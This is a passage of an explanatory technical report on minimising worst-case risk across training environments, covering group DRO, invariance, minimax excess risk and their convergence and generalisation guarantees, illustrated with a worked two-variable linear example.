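# Minimising the worst-case risk across training environments: invariant learning and the convergence of gradient methods

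## What is the worst-case risk across training environments?

Training a machine learning model means choosing its numerical settings, or parameters, so that its predictions on a collection of examples come as close as possible to the known answers. The examples often come from several sources, or environments, such as different hospitals, countries or cameras. The worst-case risk across training environments is the model's average error on whichever source it handles worst. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the examples, so a model can score well by that measure while failing badly on one small source. Minimising the worst-case risk guards against this. A more ambitious reason for minimising it is that a model with no weak source in its training data might also cope with a source from outside that data.

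Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use photographs of cows and camels to illustrate the problem. Most pictures of cows show green pasture, and most pictures of camels show desert. A model trained only to keep its average error low can therefore learn to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and then misclassify an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning an input that predicts the outcome in training but whose relation to the outcome changes between sources. The animal's shape is not spurious, because a cow has the same shape on sand as on pasture.

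A single collection of photographs doesn't show that the link between cows and grass can vary. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose there are two collections from different countries, with 80 per cent of the cows on pasture in one and 90 per cent in the other, so that the variation is visible. Shuffling the collections together, which is common practice, discards this information. They give the example of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. The original samples came from different writers working under different conditions, but MNIST's makers gave the training and test sets similar mixes of writers.

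### Risk in one environment and in the worst one

An environment is one of m probability distributions that generate the training data, indexed by e. Environment e supplies n_e examples, each consisting of an input x and its outcome y. A loss function scores a single prediction, for instance by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The risk of a model f on environment e, written R_e(f), is its expected loss there, meaning the average over an unlimited supply of fresh examples. We can't observe the risk directly. From the n_e examples we can compute only the empirical risk, which is the average loss over those examples.

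Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default in machine learning, minimises the average loss over all the training data, so each environment counts in proportion to its share of the examples, which can be tiny. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set of 4,795 training photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. If each combination of bird and background counts as an environment, ERM gives this one a weight of about 1.2 per cent. A model could get all 56 photographs wrong with little effect on its average loss.

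Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with the worst-case risk:

R_max(f) = the largest of R_1(f), …, R_m(f)

The out-of-distribution (OOD) risk looks almost the same:

R_OOD(f) = the largest R_e(f) over every e in a wider set E_all

The set E_all contains the m training environments and many more that nobody has sampled. Arjovsky and colleagues also include hypothetical environments, even ones in which someone has switched off the Sun. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* that training data alone cannot determine R_OOD(f), the maximum risk over E_all, because some of these environments supplied no data. By definition, R_OOD(f) is at least as large as R_max(f), so a model with a high worst-case training risk is certain to have a high OOD risk. Inferring a low OOD risk from a low worst-case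 training risk requires a separate argument.

The worst-case risk also depends on how wide E_all is. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) illustrates this with animal photographs. If E_all holds only pictures of animals in their natural habitats, the background is useful evidence about the species, and a model that ignores it does worse than it could. If E_all includes total darkness, every picture taken there is black and no model does well. The interesting cases lie between these extremes, and someone has to specify which environments E_all includes. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), states that the problem has no solution without assumptions on the task.

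### The maximum as a game

The worst-case risk has a second form that most algorithms work with. Take m environment weights q_1, …, q_m, none of them negative, that sum to one. Then

R_max(f) = the largest value, over all such q, of q_1 R_1(f) + … + q_m R_m(f)

A weighted average of the environments' risks cannot exceed the largest risk, and it equals the largest risk when all the weight is on that environment. For example, if the risks are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, equal weights give about 0.57, while weights of 0, 0 and 1 give the maximum of 0.9.

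Sagawa and colleagues start from the weighted form, which lets them interpret the worst-case risk as a bound on the risk in test populations. If a model's worst-case risk is 0.9, its risk is at most 0.9 on any population that mixes the training environments, whatever the proportions. Group DRO therefore protects against changes in the mix, but this guarantee does not cover environments that are not mixtures of the training environments.

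The weighted form also turns the minimisation into a game in which one player chooses the model to minimise the weighted risk and the other chooses the weights to maximise it. In the version described by Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, the players choose a model and weights in each round, and the algorithm returns the average of all the models and the average of all the weights. They define the optimisation error of this pair as the highest weighted risk of the returned model under any weights, minus the lowest weighted risk of any model under the returned weights. This error is at least as large as the amount by which the returned model's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible one, so driving it to zero solves the original problem.

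### Slopes, kinks and curvature

Whether such a procedure finds the minimum depends on the shape of the function, which a few terms describe. The definitions here follow *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (Wadia, Dandi and Jordan, 2023) and *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023).

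The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. For f(b) = b², the slope at b is 2b, so at b = 3 it is 6. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size η, from the current parameters. With η = 0.1, the first step moves b from 3 to 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, and later steps bring it closer to 0.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For example, b² is convex, but (b² − 1)² is not, because it equals 0 at b = −1 and b = 1 and rises to 1 between them. A strongly convex function curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. The function b² is strongly convex, while a straight line is convex but not strongly convex. A continuous, strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser.

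A function is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For b², the constant is 2. The absolute value |b| is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, however short the move across zero. Where a convex function has a kink like this, it has no gradient, so a subgradient is used instead. A subgradient is the slope of any line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. For |b| at zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient.

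A stationary point is a point where the gradient, or some subgradient, is zero. Every stationary point of a convex function is a minimiser, since Garrigos and Gower prove that a point minimises a convex function exactly when zero is among its subgradients there. Without convexity, a stationary point may not be a minimiser. For example, (b² − 1)² has stationary points at −1, 0 and 1, but 0 is a local maximum. The function b1² − b2² is stationary at the origin, which is a saddle point, a minimum along b1 and a maximum along b2.

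The worst-case risk R_max is convex in the parameters if every R_e is, but taking a maximum can destroy smoothness. For example, the lines b and −b are both smooth, and their maximum is |b|, which has a kink at zero. R_max has a kink wherever two environments tie for worst and their risks have different slopes. Away from ties, its gradient is that of the worst environment's risk. Convexity also depends on the weights being non-negative, and some penalised objectives allow negative weights by design.

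### A worked example with two variables

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how far apart the various goals can lie. It comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, who adapted an example of Arjovsky and colleagues. There are two inputs, X1 and X2, and an outcome Y. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

Y = X1 + noise of variance 1

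X2 = Y + noise of variance s

X1 has mean zero and variance s. The noise terms have mean zero and are independent of X1 and of each other. Let s be 1 in environment one and 4 in environment two. In the photograph example, X1 is the animal's shape and X2 is the background. X2 contains information about Y, but how much depends on s. The best prediction of Y from X2 alone is X2 times (s + 1)/(2s + 1), a factor of 2/3 in environment one and 5/9 in environment two.

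Consider a linear model that predicts b1·X1 + b2·X2. Substituting the two equations into its error gives

Y − b1·X1 − b2·X2 = (1 − b1 − b2)·X1 + (1 − b2)·(noise in Y) − b2·(noise in X2)

The three terms are independent with mean zero, so their variances add up, and the expected squared error is

R_e(b1, b2) = s(1 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b2)² + s·b2²

For a single value of s, the first term vanishes when b1 = 1 − b2, and minimising the other two then gives b2 = 1/(s + 1). The best coefficients are therefore (s/(s + 1), 1/(s + 1)), with a risk of s/(s + 1). Fitting to environment one alone gives (1/2, 1/2), and fitting to environment two alone gives (4/5, 1/5).

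Equal-weight ERM minimises the average of the two risks. Since the risk is linear in s, that average is the risk of a hypothetical environment with s = 2.5, which is minimised at (5/7, 2/7).

For the worst-case solution, subtract one risk from the other:

R_2 − R_1 = 3[(1 − b1 − b2)² + b2²]

This is never negative. Environment two is the worse one for every model, so the worst-case risk is R_2, and its minimiser is (4/5, 1/5). The example is simple because the worst environment never changes, so R_max has no kinks.

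The causal model uses only the cause of Y and has coefficients (1, 0).

| Model | (b1, b2) | Risk, environment one | Risk, environment two | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to environment one alone | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Equal-weight ERM | (5/7, 2/7) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Worst-case solution | (4/5, 1/5) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Causal model | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

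Going from ERM to the worst-case solution raises the risk by 0.09 in environment one and lowers it by 0.04 in environment two. Both models put weight on X2. The causal model has higher risk than either of them in both environments, so nobody who looked only at average or worst-case training risk would choose it. Its appeal is that it is invariant, here in every commonly used sense. It is the only linear model with the same risk in both environments, as the difference R_2 − R_1 shows. In both environments, the best coefficient on X1 alone is 1 and the mean of Y given X1 is X1. These properties need not occur together. In the original version of the example, by Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in Y also varies between environments, so the causal model keeps its coefficients and conditional mean but no longer has equal risks.

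In this example, if the weight-setter puts weight q on environment two and 1 − q on environment one, the model player faces an effective s of 1 + 3q and can reduce the weighted risk to (1 + 3q)/(2 + 3q). This rises with q, so the weight-setter does best with q = 1, where the weighted risk is 0.80, equal to the smallest worst-case risk. Bai and colleagues' optimisation error can overstate how far a model's worst-case risk exceeds this minimum, but never understates it. Suppose an algorithm stopped early and returned the ERM model with equal weights. The optimisation error would be 41/49 − 35/49, or about 0.12, while the model's worst-case risk would exceed the minimum by only 0.04.

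Environment two is the worst partly because its outcomes vary more. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the common remedy of subtracting a baseline from each risk, such as the variance of Y in that environment, before taking the maximum. With the baselines here, 2 and 5, environment one becomes the binding one and the solution moves from (4/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/2). Which environment is worst therefore depends on the baselines, which have to be chosen before any algorithm runs.

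### Optimisation, estimation and transfer

Theorems about worst-case training can give three kinds of guarantee. An optimisation guarantee means that the algorithm comes close to the minimum of its objective function after T iterations. An estimation guarantee means that a minimum computed from finitely many samples is close to the minimum of the true worst-case risk. A transfer guarantee means that a model with a low true worst-case risk in the m training environments also has a low risk in new ones.

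The first two combine in a single inequality. Write b_T for the parameters after T iterations, and put a hat on the worst-case risk when it comes from the samples. Then

R_max(b_T) − min R_max ≤ [R̂_max(b_T) − min R̂_max] + 2D

where D is the largest gap between R̂_max and R_max over all the models under consideration. The bracket is the optimisation error on the given data, and more iterations can shrink it. The term 2D bounds the estimation error, and only more samples, or a more restricted class of models, can shrink that. Some algorithms blur the line. Bai and colleagues draw fresh samples in every round and measure their optimisation error on the true risks, so that a single bound covers both sources of error.

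Transfer concerns the difference R_OOD(b_T) − R_max(b_T), which does not appear in the inequality. More samples from the same m environments do not in general close this gap. Researchers who study it often set optimisation and estimation error aside. Toyota and Fukumizu, for example, study the invariant risk minimisation objective instead and ask whether its exact solution minimises the OOD risk. They state that they assume the optimisation problem can be solved completely. In the two-variable example, the solutions come from exact formulas, so there is no optimisation or estimation error. Of all linear models, (4/5, 1/5) has the lowest worst-case risk across the two environments, but this does not establish how well it would perform at a third value of s.

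## Does doing well on the worst training environment carry over to new ones?

A low worst-case training risk carries over to any new environment that is a mixture of the training environments. For other environments, it does so only under further assumptions about how they differ from the training ones. In the two-variable example, the risk of the worst-case solution rises from 0.80 to 4.64 in a third environment outside the training range.

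### Mixtures of the training environments

Suppose that each example in a new environment P comes from training environment e with probability q_e. A new clinic, for instance, might draw 30 per cent of its patients from the population of one training hospital and 70 per cent from that of another. Then, for any model f,

R_P(f) = q_1 R_1(f) + … + q_m R_m(f) ≤ R_max(f)

The equality holds because the expected loss over a mixture is the weighted average of the expected losses over its parts. The inequality holds because no weighted average of the risks exceeds the largest one. The same fact justifies the weighted form of the worst-case risk.

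This proof holds for any model, however it was trained. The ERM model in the two-variable example, for instance, has a risk of at most 0.84 on every mixture of the two environments. Minimising the worst-case risk lowers this bound to 0.80, the lowest possible value. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) concludes from the same fact that minimising the worst-case risk over all mixtures is the same problem as minimising it over the m environments.

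For squared error, the guarantee can extend to some environments that are not mixtures of the training environments. Suppose that for an input x, the outcome averages x in one training environment and −x in another. A mixture of them produces outcomes scattered around both lines. An environment with outcomes scattered around zero for every x is not a mixture, but its conditional mean lies halfway between theirs. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, show that the guarantee covers such in-between environments if the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and the noise has the same variance. The risk is then the noise variance plus the average squared distance from the model to the conditional mean, and an in-between mean is never farther from the model than the farthest training mean. The two-variable example doesn't meet these conditions,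 because the variances of its inputs change with s.

### A third environment with s = 100

For linear models in that example, the mixture guarantee covers every s from 1 to 4, because a mixture with weight q on environment two has the same risk as an environment with s = 1 + 3q.

Now let s be 100. Given X1, the second input X2 adds almost no information about Y, because the noise in X2 has 100 times the variance of the noise in Y. All the models of interest have b1 + b2 = 1, which reduces the risk to (1 − b2)² + s·b2². The results are

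ERM, with b2 = 2/7: 25/49 + 400/49 ≈ 8.67

Worst-case solution, with b2 = 1/5: 0.64 + 4 = 4.64

Causal model, with b2 = 0: 1

The lowest risk any linear model can reach at s = 100 is 0.99, so the causal model is nearly optimal there. The worst-case solution has roughly half the risk of ERM but more than four times that of the causal model.

Which model does better depends on how large s can get. The worst-case solution has a risk of 0.64 + 0.04s, which stays below the causal model's risk of 1 until s reaches 9. ERM's risk stays below 1 until s reaches 6. If s has no upper limit, the causal model is the only linear model with a bounded risk.

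### Why the worst-case solution keeps the spurious feature

Arjovsky and colleagues give a general reason why worst-case training can fail in this way. They allow a baseline r_e for each environment and rewrite the minimisation with an extra variable M:

minimise M, subject to R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every training environment e

At the solution f*, M equals the largest baseline-adjusted risk. The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier λ_e ≥ 0 to each constraint and forms the Lagrangian

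M + λ_1(R_1(f) − r_1 − M) + … + λ_m(R_m(f) − r_m − M)

Under the conditions below, some choice of multipliers makes all its derivatives zero at the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives λ_1 + … + λ_m = 1. Setting the derivatives with respect to the model's parameters to zero gives

λ_1∇R_1(f*) + … + λ_m∇R_m(f*) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. So f* is a stationary point of an ordinary weighted average of the training risks. Only environments that tie for the maximum can have a positive multiplier.

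The argument uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which require each R_e to be differentiable at the solution and the constraints to satisfy a "qualification" that excludes certain degenerate cases. The qualification holds automatically in this problem because raising M loosens every constraint at once. R_max itself need not be differentiable, since the argument uses only the derivatives of the separate risks.

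In the two-variable example, weights of 1 − q and q give the solution b2 = 1/(2 + 3q), which lies between 0.2 and 0.5 for every q from 0 to 1. Baselines change the weights but cannot take b2 out of this range, so no choice of baselines gives the causal value of zero. Bringing b2 closer to zero than 0.2 requires a negative weight on environment one, which some penalised objectives allow.

One limit of the argument is that, without convexity, f* need not minimise the weighted average. For example, let R_1 = 1 + b − b² and R_2 = 1 − b − b² for b between −1/2 and 1/2. Their maximum is 1 + |b| − b², which is smallest at b = 0. The multipliers there are one half each, and the corresponding average, 1 − b², is largest at b = 0.

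Worst-case training can sometimes drop a spurious feature. If b is the coefficient on such a feature and the risks in two environments are (b − 1)² and (b + 1)², the worst-case solution is b = 0. The feature helps in opposite directions in the two environments, so moving b away from 0 raises one of the risks. Worst-case training might therefore drop the background if cows were mostly on grass in one country and mostly on sand in another. This reason for dropping it is absent in the original example, where most cows stand on grass in both countries.

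### A repeated game against new environments

Considering one new environment at a time leaves little scope for a theory of learning, because the worst mixture of training environments is always a single one of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore study a game that lasts T rounds. In each round, the player chooses a model, an adversary then chooses environment weights, and the player's loss is the model's weighted risk. Afterwards, the player sees the weighted risk function and can update the model. Cumulative regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If this regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

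In interpolation, the adversary must use non-negative weights that sum to one, so every new environment is a mixture of the training environments. If each environment's risk is strongly convex, the adversary can force a regret of at least a constant times log T, even though the player knows all m risks in advance. The constant grows with g², where g is the length of the gradient that the adversary can force whatever model the player chooses. If a single model minimises the risk in every environment, g is zero and the lower bound disappears.

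The player can achieve the log T rate with ERM, by always picking the model with the lowest total risk over all the environments so far. After t environments, one more round adds regret of order 1/t. ERM is minimax optimal for interpolation in the sense that no algorithm's regret grows more slowly against the worst sequence of mixtures.

This result doesn't make ERM a good way to minimise the worst-case risk. If the two environments of the running example alternate forever, the best single model in hindsight is (5/7, 2/7), the ERM solution, because the benchmark adds up the risks over all rounds. A player who cares only about the worst round would still prefer (4/5, 1/5). Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this benchmark deliberately, arguing that real environments are rarely adversarial and that preparing for the worst in every round is often too cautious.

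In the second version of the game, extrapolation, the weights still sum to one but may fall as low as −γ. The paper calls these "bounded affine combinations". In the running example, weights of −32 and 33 give exactly the risk at s = 100. Some other weights correspond to no environment. For example, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give s = −0.5, a negative variance, and the resulting "risk" falls without limit as b1 grows. The difficulty arises because a difference of two convex functions need not be convex.

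Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, when the adversary sees each model before choosing weights. Their proof uses a model with one parameter b and two environments, with risks b² and b⁴ + b²/(2γ). When the player picks b between −1 and 1, the adversary gives the environments weights 1 + γ and −γ, so the combined risk is (1/2 + γ)b² − γb⁴. Otherwise, the adversary puts all the weight on the first environment.

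If the player mostly stays outside the interval, the loss is at least 1 on each of those rounds, while b = 0 would have given zero loss. If the player mostly stays inside it, the loss is never below zero, while a large fixed b would have given a large negative loss. The regret is at least T/2 in both cases.

Slow-growing regret is possible in principle against a weaker adversary, who must fix the whole sequence before the game starts. But achieving it is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. The proof takes the known hard problem of finding the size of the largest set of vertices in a network with no two joined by an edge, and turns it into an instance of the game. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the network to build two strongly convex risks whose extrapolation has a minimum of one divided by that size.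 A player with slow-growing regret would soon come close enough to the minimum to estimate the size within a factor of two, which no efficient algorithm can do unless P = NP.

With unlimited computation, the gap between the two games is modest. When extrapolating against the weaker adversary, no algorithm can achieve regret below order √T. A noisy version of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the total risk before minimising it, attains this rate if it can use a solver for non-convex problems. The paper presents this as support for regularisation, since the noise acts as a regulariser.

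These theorems assume that every new environment reweights the same m risks, with known limits on the weights, and that the player sees the exact risk function after each round. They also allow the player to do badly in any one round as long as the average improves. A guarantee about average regret over many rounds doesn't protect a hospital that installs a model once, in a place with s = 100. The hardness result covers the worst choice of risks, so particular extrapolation problems can be easy. In the running example, the risk remains convex for every positive s.

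### When one environment is noisier than the others

The maximum has a further weakness even when the future resembles the training data. Suppose the outcome in environment e is a function f_e of the inputs plus noise of variance v_e. The squared-error risk is then

R_e(f) = v_e + the average of (f_e(X) − f(X))² in environment e

No model can reduce v_e. Freni and colleagues point out that the environment with the largest v_e can determine the maximum risk, and that minimising that maximum may then reduce accuracy in other environments for small gains in that one.

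*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two distributions and two candidate estimates of a mean. The first distribution always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. Worst-case training selects 0.6 because its larger risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the other estimate. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 raises the risk on the first distribution by 0.21 and lowers it by only 0.03 on the second, where most of the risk is unavoidable noise.

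Their remedy is to minimise the largest excess risk, which is the risk minus the lowest risk that any allowed model could reach in the same environment:

excess_e(f) = R_e(f) − min over g of R_e(g)

Agarwal and Zhang call excess risk "regret" and their method minimax regret optimisation. This report uses "excess risk" to avoid confusion with the cumulative regret of the repeated game. In Agarwal and Zhang's example, the largest excess risk is 0.03 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.21 for the estimate 0.6, so the method picks 0.3.

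Freni and colleagues prove that the mixture guarantee also holds for excess risk. The lowest risk achievable on a mixture of environments is at least the weighted average of the lowest risks achievable in each, because no single model can do better in an environment than that environment's best model. A model's excess risk on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of its excess risks in the environments, and so at most the largest of them.

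Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which their own method makes the worse choice. Model A has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two environments. Model B has a risk slightly above 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. A third model has risks of 0 and 1. The largest excess risk is 0.5 for A and slightly more for B, so their method selects A. Worst-case training selects B, which is almost as good as A in the first environment and far better in the second. Their method makes the worse choice because it measures excess risk in the first environment against the third model's risk of zero, which neither A nor B comes near.

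### Excess risk in the two-variable example

The lowest risks in the running example are 1/2 and 4/5. For any b2, setting b1 = 1 − b2 minimises both risks at once, and completing the square gives

excess_e = (s + 1)(b2 − 1/(s + 1))²

This is 2(b2 − 1/2)² in environment one and 5(b2 − 1/5)² in environment two. As b2 rises from 1/5 to 1/2, the first falls and the second rises, so the largest excess risk is smallest where the two are equal:

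√2(1/2 − b2) = √5(b2 − 1/5)

The solution is b2 = 1/√10, or about 0.316, with an excess risk of about 0.068 in both environments.

| Model | b2 | Excess risk, environment one | Excess risk, environment two | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to environment one alone | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 25.25 |
| Minimax excess risk | 0.316 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 10.47 |
| Equal-weight ERM | 0.286 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 8.67 |
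| Worst-case solution | 0.200 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 4.64 |
| Causal model | 0.000 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Minimising the largest excess risk puts more weight on the spurious feature than either ERM or the worst-case solution, and the resulting model does worse than both at s = 100. The noise in Y has variance 1 in both environments, so subtracting the lowest attainable risk doesn't correct for any difference in noise. That risk is lower in environment one only because X2 tracks Y more closely there. The subtraction therefore penalises models that don't use X2, and the causal model has the highest excess risk in the table.

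Excess risk is therefore a good correction when environments differ in noise that no model can remove, but a poor one when they differ in how informative a spurious feature is. The training risks alone are not enough to tell which case applies, so deciding whether to use it requires knowing how the data arose.

### Rates for minimising the largest excess risk

Agarwal and Zhang analyse a pooled sample and a finite list of test distributions, each of which reweights the pooled distribution. If the test distributions are the training environments themselves, and the loss is bounded and does not change too abruptly with the prediction, their bound implies that the estimated model's largest excess risk exceeds the smallest possible value, E*, by at most a term of order 1/√n_e. Here n_e is the size of the smallest environment, and the order ignores logarithms and the complexity of the model class.

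For squared error, when the average of any two allowed models is also allowed, the extra term shrinks to order √(E*/n_e) + 1/n_e. It reaches order 1/n_e only when E* is close to zero, meaning that one model is nearly the best in every environment. Agarwal and Zhang show that the ordinary worst-case risk has no such fast rate by constructing two distributions for which the gap between this risk and its minimum is at least of order √(log n/n) with high probability, where n is the size of the pooled sample. Excess risk allows the faster rate because it compares two models on the same examples, so much of the random variation cancels.

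They compute the solution by alternating between two steps. The first finds the model with the lowest weighted risk under the current environment weights, and the second multiplies each weight by an exponential factor that grows with that environment's excess risk. The optimisation error falls as 1/√T over T rounds. But each round requires a complete ERM fit, and they suggest about n² rounds to bring the optimisation error down to the level of the estimation error.

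Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace the complete fits with cheap updates from random samples. The obstacle is that nobody knows the lowest risk in each environment beforehand. Their first method works in three stages:

1. Train a separate model on each environment for T steps.
2. Estimate the risk of each of these models from T fresh samples per environment.
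3. Subtract the estimates from the risks and solve the resulting game between a shared model and the environment weights, again for T steps.

All the training uses stochastic mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that works from random samples. Here it updates the environment weights by multiplication. With 3mT samples in total, the optimisation error is of order √(log m/T), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of m·log(m)/ε² samples. This nearly matches the known lower bound of order m/ε² for ordinary group DRO, so subtracting the lowest risks adds little to the number of samples needed.

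The three-stage method needs T in advance and gives no usable answer before its last stage, so Zhang and colleagues also run all the stages at the same time. In round t they draw one example from each environment and update m separate models, one shared model, and the weights. The weight update uses the shared model's loss minus the separate model's loss on the same example. This difference is a biased estimate of the excess risk because the separate model is still training, but the bias shrinks as training continues.

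With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the error after t rounds is of order

(log² t + √(log m)·log^1.5 t)/√t

The proof assumes convex risks, a bounded set of parameters, bounded gradients and losses between 0 and 1. Squared error on normally distributed data violates the last assumption unless the loss is capped. The method also has to store m + 1 models. When m is large, the paper suggests comparing the shared model with a single reference model instead, such as the one with the lowest average risk.

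Zhang and colleagues also give a variant for unequal sample sizes. It multiplies each environment's excess risk by a factor p_e that grows with its sample size n_e, and it uses larger batches where data are plentiful, because taking equally many samples from every environment would waste most of the data from the larger ones. For smooth risks, the excess risk in environment e under this scheme is at most c/p_e plus a term of order log(m)/√n_e, provided n_e is no larger than the square of the smallest sample size. If the smallest environment has 100 examples, the second term for an environment with 10,000 is proportional to 0.01 instead of 0.1.

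The constant c is the smallest achievable value of the largest scaled excess risk. It is zero only if one model is optimal in every environment. In the running example, the optimal models are (1/2, 1/2) and (4/5, 1/5), so c is positive and more data would not remove this part of the bound.

### When ERM approaches the causal model

ERM sometimes does as well on new environments as methods designed for them. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, attribute this to large differences between the training environments. Their linear example has the same structure as the two-variable one, but the noise in Y can also vary. Let u_e be its variance in environment e and w_e the variance of the noise in X2. With equal amounts of data from each environment, ERM on the pooled data gives

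b2 = (u_1 + … + u_m)/(u_1 + … + u_m + w_1 + … + w_m)

In the running example this is 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7, as before. Zheng and Teng's formula instead averages the coefficients of separate fits, which would give 0.35. ERM approaches the causal model when the summed noise in X2 is far larger than the summed noise in Y, as they state.

That condition concerns the amount of noise and does not require it to differ between environments. If s were 100 in every training environment, there would be no distribution shift, but ERM would still give X2 a coefficient of about 0.01. Zheng and Teng's regression experiment doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. They compare three environments with s from 1 to 3 against thirty with s from 1 to 30, and find that ERM comes closer to the true model with the thirty. But the wider range also has a higher average s, which alone would reduce b2 from 0.33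 to 0.06 by the pooled formula.

Their image experiment has the same ambiguity. It uses a two-class version of the MNIST digits in which the colour usually matches the label in training but mismatches it 90 per cent of the time in the test environment. ERM reached 28.3 per cent test accuracy when the training mismatch rates were 10 and 20 per cent, and 49.5 per cent when they were 10 and 50 per cent. The second pair of training environments differs more, but its colour is also a weaker clue to the label on average. Even 49.5 per cent is no better than guessing between two classes, and a model trained on grey images reached 64.5 per cent.

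Zheng and Teng also prove error bounds that fall as α grows, where α is only an upper limit on how much the environments differ. Identical environments satisfy any such limit, so the bounds cannot show that larger differences reduce the error.

A separate proposition in the paper states that ERM finds an invariant predictor if the causal relation between inputs and outcome is linear and unaffected by the environment or by other variables. This assumption must rule out inputs like X2, because in the running example ERM uses X2 even though the effect of X1 on Y never changes. The paper acknowledges that few real data sets would satisfy the assumption.

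### When the training environments leave the risk undetermined

The failure at s = 100 did not come from a lack of information. Because the risk is linear in s, two environments determine it for every other value:

R at s = 100 = R_1 + 33(R_2 − R_1)

For the worst-case solution this is 0.68 + 33 × 0.12 = 4.64. Anyone who knew that new environments differ only in s could have calculated this value from the training risks R_1 and R_2, but minimising their maximum makes no use of the difference between them.

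Sometimes the training environments don't contain enough information to identify a model that will carry over to new ones. If the example is changed so that only the variance of X1 differs between the training environments, and the noise in X2 keeps a variance of 1, the model (1/2, 1/2) is optimal in both. It passes every usual test of invariance, since its risk and coefficients are the same in both environments and it gives the correct conditional mean. Yet its risk is 25.25 if the noise in X2 later reaches a variance of 100. The same training data could also have come from a process in which X1 and X2 both cause Y with coefficients of one half, and then (1/2, 1/2) would be the right model for that shift. No algorithm can tell from these environments which process produced the data.

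In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang work out the best that any linear model can do in such cases. In their setting, the outcome is a fixed linear function of the inputs plus noise, hidden factors may link the noise to the inputs, and each environment shifts the inputs. The training data determine the true coefficients only along directions in which the training environments shifted the inputs. The paper defines the worst-case robust risk as the largest risk over all permitted test shifts and all possible true models consistent with the training data.

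For a single unseen direction the calculation is short. Let the true coefficient there be any number between −C and C, let the model use b, and let the new shift have mean square h. The shift adds h times the squared difference between the true coefficient and b. In the worst case the true coefficient has size C and the opposite sign to b, which adds

h(C + |b|)²

The robust risk is smallest at b = 0, where it equals hC², so even the best model's robust risk grows in proportion to h. Kostin and colleagues prove that the optimal model uses no information from the unseen directions when the unseen shifts are large, though it may use some when they are smaller.

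A model can ignore an unseen direction without being the causal model. In the altered example, the training shifts move X1 and X2 together, so the unseen direction is the difference between them. A model that ignores this direction has b1 = b2, which is a compromise between two opposite causal accounts that fit the data equally well.

Pooled least squares, which is ERM with squared error, generally keeps some weight in the unseen directions, so its robust risk rises more steeply with h. The same holds for anchor regression, a method that guards against stronger versions of the training shifts. Kostin and colleagues tested these methods on single-cell gene-expression data, using 28 prediction problems that each had one gene as the outcome and three others as inputs. They trained on unmodified cells and cells with one input gene switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off,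 anchor regression was among the best methods. Once a third of the test cells came from experiments on a different input gene, it did worse than pooled least squares. A model built to minimise the worst-case robust risk did better than both, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts.

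## How do added penalties discourage environment-specific features?

The worst-case solution kept a coefficient of 0.2 on the spurious feature X2 because group DRO's environment weights cannot be negative. Penalised objectives go further by adding a penalty for differences between environments. Risk extrapolation penalises differences in risk, while invariant risk minimisation penalises a model if a different final step would improve its predictions in some environment. In the two-variable example, both lead to the causal model as the penalty grows. Neither does so in every problem, and both can make a convex problem non-convex.

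### Negative weights and the gap between risks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) extends group DRO to the weights of the extrapolation game, which may be as low as −γ. For a given model, the objective of this method, called minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), is the largest weighted risk that these weights can produce.

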